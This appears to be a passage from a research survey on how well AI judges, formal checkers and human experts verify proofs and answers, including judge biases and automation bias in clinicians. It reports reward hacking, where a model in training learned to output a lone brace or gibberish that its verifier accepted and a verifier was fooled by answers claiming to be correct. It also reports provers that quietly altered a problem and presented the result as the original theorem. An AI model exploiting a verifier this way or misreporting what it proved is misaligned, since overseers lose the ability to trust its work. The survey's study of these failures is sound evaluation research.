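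On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, agreed with the human experts 84% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, Llama picked the correct answer 66% of the time and Opus 96%, where guessing would give about 50%. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with people would have had little reason to pay over five times as much for Opus, and would have ended up with a judge that is wrong on about a third of the JudgeBench questions.

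Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They warn that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, because their own estimate of one third for chance agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, since the percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie and κ apparently includes them.

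### Written proofs and code in the Ramanujan Challenge

The most detailed recent test of judges on research mathematics came from a public contest. In July and August 2026, the Ramanujan Machine group at the Technion invited proofs of ten formulas for constants such as π. The organizers had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Anyone can check the formulas numerically, so the hard part was judging the proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 228 submissions, which contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and over a million lines of code.

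The grading covered 137 submissions, excluding older versions, entries that matched no particular problem, and entries on the two conjectures. Human reviewers graded the written proof and the code separately. They rated 54 written proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 as having major issues. Among the 120 submissions with code, they rated the code correct in 25, partial in 65 and as having major issues in 30. Some of the code was in Lean, and the rest was for computer algebra (manipulating formulas symbolically).

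Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded the same work twice. In one condition each model had only the problem and the submission. In the other it also had the output of an evaluation pipeline:

1. A script runs the Python files and builds the Lean code, noting crashes, unfinished proofs and added axioms.
2. One AI agent summarizes the written proof and lists its problems. Another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material.
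3. A further agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts, such as code that checks a formula numerically where the proof needs an exact result.
4. The grader reads all this together with the submission and gives its verdict.

To keep the comparison fair, Sorani and colleagues capped the cost of each verdict and counted the summaries toward that cap. The table combines the three graders' results, and its last row can be calculated from the reviewers' totals.

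| | Written proofs, without pipeline | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| False acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| False acceptances, as a share of verdicts on work that was not correct | 11.6% | 8.0% | 29.8% | 14.7% |

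On code, the graders without the pipeline did no better than always answering "partial", which would also have matched the reviewers 54.2% of the time. The pipeline helped all three models, Haiku the most (from 59% to 72%), and halved the false acceptances. Running the code probably explains part of these gains, but no one tested the steps separately.

On written proofs, the pipeline mainly made the graders stricter. They accepted fewer incorrect proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28% to 36%. They were right about whether a proof was correct 82% of the time without the pipeline and 81% with it. Of the proofs they called correct, 80% were correct without the pipeline and 84% with it. That is a small gain for a user who wants to rely on acceptances, but the graders accepted about a tenth fewer correct proofs.

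The reviewers' verdicts are an imperfect standard. When the reviewers graded the written proofs and the computer-algebra code, they could see summaries written by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they paid special attention to the issues these flagged. If the graders' summaries flagged the same issues, agreement in the pipeline condition would be inflated. This can't explain why agreement fell on written proofs, but it makes the gain on code more doubtful. However, a Lean expert graded the Lean code without summaries, and all the code that passed as correct included Lean. The team has released the individual verdicts, so somebody could check whether the gain holds for Lean submissions alone.

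Only one reviewer graded each part, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Without that figure, it is hard to say how far 66% is from the best a judge could do.

None of the Lean code that contained an unfinished proof or an added axiom counted as correct, compared with 58% of the other Lean submissions. Only 11% of the written proofs that came with such code were correct, compared with 49% of those that came with the other submissions. A formal check that takes minutes can therefore give some evidence about whether the accompanying written proof is correct, even though it doesn't examine that proof.

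### What strictness costs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a judging agent that accepts a proof only when every step has passed. The agent splits the proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in more detail. It must give a proof or a precise source for every outside theorem it uses. Sun tested it on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions were unpublished when the set appeared. Experts had already found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

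| Judge | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Right overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 0 | 3 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three trials. The agent accepted no invalid proofs, but its overall score was no better than that of a model reading one sentence at a time. The two differ by one proof in each column, and 21 proofs are too few to rank them.

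The three false rejections are more informative than the scores. Two came from a problem that described a matrix as positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on its diagonal. The proofs inverted the diagonal entries, which fails if any is zero. Specialists in the area assume these entries are positive, so they saw no gap. The agent did not make this assumption and rejected both proofs. A stricter judge will make more errors of this kind in fields where authors leave many assumptions unstated.

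The prompt may matter as much as the rest of the judging setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when Sun asked it to find flaws or gaps instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included public discussion of these problems. Sun may well be right, and any test built from published material carries this risk.

### A verifier that made no false acceptances

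*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes proofs for open problems and checks them. The system's verifier first compares the proved theorem with the original problem, word by word, and opens each cited source to see whether it contains the quoted theorem. It goes through the argument step by step only if these checks succeed.

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects. In the runs where GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts confirmed all 17.

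This record is impressive but short. Even if the 17 were independent, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would get all 17 right about once in twenty tries. They probably weren't independent, because QED solved problems in only five projects and several of the 17 must be closely related. An and colleagues do not count how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct, which matters to anyone who wants to find good proofs and not only avoid bad ones.

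### Screening 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 that the site listed as open. Aletheia has its own verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the count at each stage:

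- 700 problems went in.
- 212 responses came out as potentially correct.
- Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them. The other 12 were ambiguous.
- 137 of the 200 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct.
- 13 of those 63 solved the problem that Erdős meant.

Fewer than a third of the gradable responses that the AI verifier accepted were correct. No one graded the 488 it did not accept, but the counts still give a minimum false acceptance rate. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong responses, or 22%. If some of them were right, there were fewer wrong responses and the rate was higher.

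The drop from 63 to 13 has a different cause. The other 50 proofs were valid, so a verifier that checked only soundness would have passed them, but they solved misread or misstated versions of the problems, which were often trivial. Aletheia had not received the website's conventions for technical terms, so it often chose a legitimate but unintended meaning.

Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature for earlier solutions was longer and more arduous than checking the mathematics. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The team at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions, but the number fell to five as experts found earlier work or flaws in the problem statements. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to know that they had solved it.

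### Why these figures are hard to compare

| | Ramanujan written proofs, without pipeline | QED | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | 411 verdicts on 137 proofs | 214 candidates | 700 problems |
| Accepted | 145 | 17 | 212 |
| Share of acceptances that were right | 80% | 100% | 32% of the 200 gradable |
| Correct work wrongly rejected | 28% | unknown | unknown |

The third row is not a reliable ranking of the judges, because most of the gap between 80% and 32% could come from how many of the proofs they judged were correct. In the Ramanujan Challenge, 39% of the written proofs were correct, while only 63 of the 700 Erdős attempts, or 9%, are known to be correct. If the Ramanujan graders had judged 700 attempts of which 63 were correct, with the same error rates, they would have accepted about 45 correct attempts and 74 wrong ones. Only 38% of their acceptances would then have been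 correct, which is close to the 32% that Aletheia's verifier achieved with an older model.

The same explanation does not account for QED's result. Few of the proofs it checked seem to have been correct either, unless its verifier rejected many good ones. Its checking may have been better, but the flaws may also have been easier to see, or the experts' own problems may have been stated more clearly than those on the Erdős list.

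Selection affects all three. Contestants in the Ramanujan Challenge chose their problems and decided which solutions were good enough to submit. QED's prover revises each attempt using the verifier's last report, so the verifier sees many versions of the same argument. Standards of correctness also differ. The Ramanujan Challenge counts a proof with one non-central gap as partial, and therefore not correct, while the Erdős study counts a sound proof of a trivial misreading as technically correct. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that benchmark accuracy and results on open problems are different achievements and do not belong on one scale of capability.

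### Final answers

Judging is easier when a question has a short, known answer, because a rule-based verifier, a simple kind of formal checker, can compare a response with that answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on language models' answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. When the verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because those answers had an unexpected form. For example, a verifier may not match 0.5π with 90°, or three hours with 180 minutes.

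The programs rejected correct answers more often as the answering model got stronger, because a stronger model solves problems whose answers take more complicated forms. They also rejected correct answers far more often outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of the correct answers.

A model can recheck answers that the program rejects, so that the two verifiers form a cascade. The best model that Huang and colleagues tried, a small one trained for this purpose, accepted 86% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. On the hardest dataset, adding a model raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%.

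Models do not always have the advantage. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 250 problems that people chose because the answers are hard to verify, with three models' answers to each.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptances that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| Better rule-based program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
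| Small model trained to compare answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
| Reward model, lenient cut-off | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, strict cut-off | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

A reward model scores the quality of an answer, and the user decides what score counts as a pass. Here the better rule-based matcher beat the trained model on every measure, even though the same model had done so well at recovering wrongly rejected answers. The two matchers also differ from each other more than the better one differs from the model, so it is worth trying a better matcher before replacing one with a model.

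### When a model trains against its judge

All these figures describe answers that were not optimized to pass the verifier. When a verifier provides the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes the answers it accepts more likely. If it accepts some kind of wrong answer, the model will tend to come across it during training and produce more of it.

Huang and colleagues found that a verifier can improve on a fixed test yet work less well in training. They first trained a model using a rule-based program to check answers, with a small, general-purpose language model as backup. The trained model averaged 57.3 on mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 when the program worked alone. They then trained the backup model to verify answers. On a fixed test, it now recognized 62% of the correct answers the program had missed, up from 49%, and fewer of its acceptances were wrong. But when they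 used it to train a model, the rewards jumped after about 450 rounds while the true share of correct answers collapsed. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Its best test score was 55.6, barely higher than with the program alone.

They then tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of nonsense answer. A prefix asserting that the answer was correct fooled the original small model 22% of the time and the specially trained version 35% of the time. Larger models generally did better, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics fell for one kind of trick 38% of the time, while the general model of the same size never did. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones would probably reject a lone brace, but a stronger model in training could still exploit any errors it found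 in them.

The most robust verifiers in the study gave a verdict without writing any reasoning first. One of them accepted no more than about 1% of nonsense answers in the main categories, and a model trained against it for a full run never learned to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning makes a verifier easier to fool because a misleading answer can influence that reasoning.

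Another defence is to limit what the judge can decide. In Tao and colleagues' method, a rule-based program sorts answers into accepted and rejected, and a reward model only ranks the answers within each group. If the score range for each group is narrow, a rejected answer that the reward model overrates still earns less than an accepted one. On hard-to-verify problems, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for one trained with the program alone and 54.6 for one trained with the reward model alone.

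Similar pressure can arise without training. QED's prover receives the verifier's objections and tries again, and An and colleagues noticed that models sometimes changed the problem between attempts. For example, they would add an assumption or prove a special case, then present the result as the original theorem. The word-by-word comparison in QED's verifier is meant to prevent this. A judge's error rate may therefore be higher on answers that have been through several rounds of its own criticism than on ordinary answers.

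### Facts, references and open-ended quality

A model judge that has a reference answer only needs to compare the response with it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the known answer and asked whether a response matched it, then had two people do the same for 1,000 examples. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with theirs at a κ of 0.93, and at 0.91 on the science questions. This is far above the 0.50 that newer models reached on the Ramanujan proofs, though proofs are also harder and had three possible grades. These results don't measure how much the reference itself helps, which would require testing the judge on the same questions without the answers.

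The drawback is that a reference exists only if someone already knows the answer. For new claims, search can sometimes supply a substitute. A question like "Does this article contain this theorem?" is much easier to answer with the article open than from memory. An and colleagues found that, without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 put in research proofs were faulty. Some theorems were invented, some links did not work, and some sources did not contain the claim. They do not report the exact percentage or how many faults remained once the verifier opened each source, so the benefit of search here is plausible but unmeasured.

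Search also introduces errors. Sun warns that an agent may find a genuine theorem and apply it where its conditions do not hold. Finding a theorem in an older paper shows that the result is not new, but a failed search does not prove that it is new.

For open-ended quality, such as which of two essays is better, people's preferences are usually the only standard. RewardBench contains 2,981 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested picked that response between 83% and 96% of the time. On MT-Bench, they agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time. Agreement there has barely improved, from 83.2% for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 83.6% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 67% to 81% on JudgeBench, even with GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning switched off. MT-Bench scores have probably plateaued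 because people disagree with one another about quality, so a judge can't match them all.

### Order, length and style

A judge is biased if something irrelevant changes its verdict. The best-known example is the order in which the judge sees two answers. Earlier studies found that swapping the answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts. Among the judges that Norman and colleagues tested up to April 2026, the median share of verdicts that changed was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position about 69% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of neutral.

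Asking about a pair in both orders reveals this bias, but repeating the question in the same order does not. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it saw the same pair in the same order, because it made the same mistake each time.

By October 2026, the order of the answers hardly affected verdicts from the newest general models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by changing one irrelevant feature of a pair of answers at a time and counting how many verdicts flipped, beyond those that flip when the same prompt is run twice. They also tested eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. These cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 language models and were more consistent. But despite good calibration,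 all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and several sided with an answer because most people supposedly preferred it.

Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Both answers were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the test shows that tone can outweigh clarity but leaves open whether it would get a false claim accepted.

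Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which the longer answer contained either filler or more real content. Most of its five models tended to prefer longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 tended to prefer shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five preferred it at least 88% of the time. A correlation across a whole benchmark can miss a preference that shows up in pairs built to expose it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than order in judges that also read images.

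Many judges also favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* found this among judges of images and text. In *Judging the Judges*, the preference varied from model to model, and judges did not always favour their own model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that just labelling an answer as the judge's own or another's can sway the verdict in either direction.

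In verification, the more serious form of this bias is a model missing the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. In early versions of QED, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own arguments. The later runs with no false acceptances also mostly used GPT-5.5 in both roles, but the verifier received only the problem, the finished proof and specific things to check. This suggests that a same-model judge can work under the right conditions, though 17 acceptances are too few to show that it no longer misses its own flaws.

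Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between two answers. A verification question usually concerns a single claim, so the order of answers can't bias the verdict. Length, tone and an impressive citation still can. A user can't test the judge by swapping two answers, but can run a similar test by rewriting the claim in plainer or longer form, without changing its content, and asking again.

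## Human experts, alone and after seeing a machine's verdict

Questions that neither a formal checker nor a model judge can settle go to people. For some of these, a person's answer is the only standard. On the others, experts can be wrong, and seeing a machine's verdict first changes which mistakes they make.

### Questions that only people can settle

If someone asks for a proof of one theorem and gets a proof of a slightly different one, only the person who asked can say whether it will do. Fifty of the valid proofs in the Erdős study fell short because they proved a slightly different theorem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case from First Proof, the problem set that Sun used. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who set it had no complete answer, and their own proof of the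 inequality covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system showed that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that it holds for infinitely many values, including 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The wording of the problem did not settle whether this was enough. Three referees decided that it was, subject to minor revisions.

Whether a result matters is partly a question of taste. Another problem was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a collection of objects that the numbers count. Three systems each found a different correct one. The referees liked one of them best, and thought it simpler than the human solution but more contrived. A formal checker could confirm that each collection has the right size, but not that mathematicians will find it natural. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure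 whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people are by definition the more accurate judges of human preferences. This works for a person's own preferences, but not for contested values. If two people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on euthanasia is fair, neither of them is the expert. They can agree on a procedure, such as a vote or a written policy, and a verifier can then check answers against the policy.

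### How far experts agree

Most verification questions have a right answer, even if nobody knows it. One way to estimate how often experts find it is to have several of them judge the same work separately. When two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong. So if they disagree on a share d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. It may be much higher, because they can also agree on a wrong answer.

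First Proof's second round had 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems. About 30 specialists graded them in June 2026. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which AI system had written it. They chose between "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. In doubtful cases, referees were to call a revision minor if they thought another mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix.

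In their final decisions, the editors passed 17 solutions and failed 22. Their summaries don't mention any solution that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. They mention only smaller differences, such as one referee choosing "essentially flawless" and another "minor revisions". However, the referees worked at a two-day meeting where they could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, and they debated at least one borderline case, so referees working alone would probably have agreed less often.

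A second group of experts did work independently. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had ten mathematicians grade 56 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first round, with at least three experts for each problem. The experts unanimously judged 16 proofs correct and 33 incorrect. They disagreed or were unsure about the other seven, or one in eight. But 30 of the 56 proofs came from three weak systems, and the experts unanimously failed 29 of those. Of the remaining 26 proofs, six (23%) had no unanimous verdict. Experts agree more easily about bad proofs than about proofs good enough to be worth escalating.

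Zhao and colleagues also had a panel grade the four systems from First Proof's second round. The costs they report match First Proof's to the dollar, so the panel apparently read the same solutions. The table shows how many solutions passed.

| System | First Proof's referees | Zhao and colleagues' panel |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 3 |
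| Princeton Momus | 1 | 1 |

The two groups must have disagreed about at least four solutions, even leaving out ProofCouncil, which had no solution to one problem in First Proof's run. There may have been more disagreements, because those in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Different treatment of citations may explain some of the gap. First Proof told its referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible solution however bad its citations were, and several of the solutions it passed had, in the referees' view, egregious omissions. The other panel's instructions did not include this rule. Zhao and colleagues were also comparing these systems with their own, although the panel did not know which system had written each solution.

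Agreement also depends on the question. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct but only 59.9% of the time on whether it was significant. Part of that gap arises because significance had three levels and correctness had two, so scientists were less likely to agree on significance by chance. By the d/2 rule, the scientists' average error rate on correctness was at least 7%.

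Experts overlap much less in the problems they notice. A second human reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms. So two experts will usually agree that something is a flaw once someone points it out, but each is likely to miss most of the flaws the other finds.

Verdicts on whole papers combine all these differences. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues recall that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). This is better than chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would reject three quarters of each other's choices. If they instead rejected half, they would agree on 75% of all papers, for a Cohen's κ of only 0.33. Accept-or-reject decisions also depend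 on significance and on how much room a conference has, so these results don't show whether reviewers can recognize a false theorem, but they are another reason to ask narrow questions.

Even a narrow question may need a specialist. One solution in First Proof's second round cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions are possible but have probability zero. The whole argument depended on the difference. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. They also noticed that the AI solutions often worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest ones with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who judges a proof by how careful it seems overall will tend to accept such solutions. According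 to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some solutions from the first round, which had no formal grading, nearly impossible to vet.

### Automation bias and justified trust

An expert who receives an escalated question may also see the lower tier's verdict. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is a reviewer's tendency to follow a machine's verdict when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A referee makes an error of commission by rejecting a sound proof because a model judge reported a nonexistent gap, and an error of omission by overlooking a real gap because the judge reported none.

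Following a machine is often sensible, however, because it can make a reviewer more accurate. The same trust can also make the reviewer useless as a check on the machine. In an invented example, a judge is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time, whether or not the judge is right. After seeing the judge's verdicts, the reviewer gets 95% of the 900 right but only 40% of the other 100. That makes 895 correct answers, compared with 750 alone. But the reviewer now catches only 40 of the judge's 100 mistakes instead of 75, and the judge by itself would have been right 900 times.

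More generally, let q be the share of the machine's verdicts that are right, g the reviewer's gain in accuracy on those cases, and l the loss on the others. Showing the verdict changes the reviewer's accuracy by

qg − (1 − q)l,

which is positive when q is greater than l/(g + l). In the example, g is 20 percentage points and l is 35, so showing the verdict raises the reviewer's accuracy whenever the judge is right more than 64% of the time. To work this out for a real reviewer, an experiment has to measure accuracy with right verdicts, with wrong verdicts and with none. Many experiments leave out the last.

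Correct machine advice makes experts more accurate, and wrong advice makes them less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. If this carries over to mathematics, a referee checking a thirty-page proof would defer more than a radiologist reading one image.

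### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

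| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study had no condition in which radiologists read without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The 60-point drop in the first row therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would account for 40 points of the drop and correct ones for 20.

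*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

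Experience also protected readers in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging. On malignant cases, misleading estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of residents early in their training, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. The early residents were weak at part of the task even with correct advice, so their errors were partly due to lack of skill. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even very experienced readers did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. All three studies suggest that expertise reduces the bias, but they are too small to show whether it can ever remove it.

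The examples so far are mostly errors of commission, but an eye-tracking study of mammography shows errors of omission. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. On these images they also fixated on the cancer less often and for less time. A reminder to think for themselves might help readers who search carefully and then defer to the AI, but these readers had searched less, and someone who never looked at the right place has no evidence with which to question the AI's verdict.

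### Physicians with faulty advice from a language model

The suggestions shown to the radiologists were bare categories. A language model adds a fluent explanation, and physicians can usually choose whether to ask for one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this setup, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers deliberately inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model.

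The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower, according to a newsletter by Patel. For the single most likely diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. A 20-hour course and the freedom to ignore the model were therefore not enough to keep faulty advice from lowering these physicians' scores. The trial doesn't support Patel's description of the gap as the effect of exposure to AI, because both groups had access to the AI and only the quality of the advice differed. It also doesn't support his conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't establish how large the gap would have been without it.

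The effect may be smaller in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because a physician could accept an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the average note.

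Across many kinds of task, a person and a machine working together do not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues take this as the main message of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. A team is more likely to beat both of its members when the person alone is better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. The first condition suggests escalating to people the questions on which they are still better than the machine, even if the machine is better overall.

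### Rare errors and escalated cases

Escalation also changes how many bad cases a reviewer sees, which matters because of the low-prevalence effect: people who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than when it is common. A simple model shows that this can happen to a perfectly attentive reader. Suppose a referee forms a suspicion score for each proof. Sound proofs score 0 on average and flawed ones 2, both with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. The referee rejects every proof that scores above some cut-off. If b is the base rate of flawed proofs, the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes overall is

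1 + ½ ln[(1 − b)/b].

| Base rate | Cut-off | Flawed proofs missed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 83% | 0.2% |

The referee is equally good at telling sound proofs from flawed ones in every row. But when flaws are rare, most suspicious-looking proofs are sound, so a referee who wants to be right as often as possible accepts them. If missing a flaw is much worse than rejecting a sound proof, the referee should reject proofs at a lower level of suspicion. A referee's sense of what looks suspicious may, however, shift with how common flaws are in the pile, regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

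A cascade sorts papers into groups with very different rates of flawed proofs. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 papers, 40% of the 200 escalated papers had a flawed proof, compared with 1.5% of the 660 that the judge accepted with high confidence. An expert who reads the escalated papers often sees flaws and may become too ready to reject, while one who spot-checks the confident acceptances rarely sees a flaw and is therefore more likely to miss it.

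*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that using AI to sort mammograms by expected risk may subconsciously shift a radiologist's cut-off, because the reading list then contains a larger share of cancers than the ordinary lists that benchmarks are based on. A reviewer's accuracy on unsorted cases may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated ones.

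The experiments on automation bias also use unusually high error rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. In a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* put errors into three of six cases. A good model judge would make fewer mistakes, so trusting it would be more reasonable, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would also catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the participants in these experiments did.

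### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested escalation and automation bias together on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and the correct label was the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking.

Their model judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It worked in five steps:

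1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selected verbatim quotations from the results.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The judge repeated this process 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded the attempts with formatting errors, which left about 33, and the most common verdict among these became the final one. The judge's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with the final verdict, between 50% and 100%, and it was fairly well calibrated.

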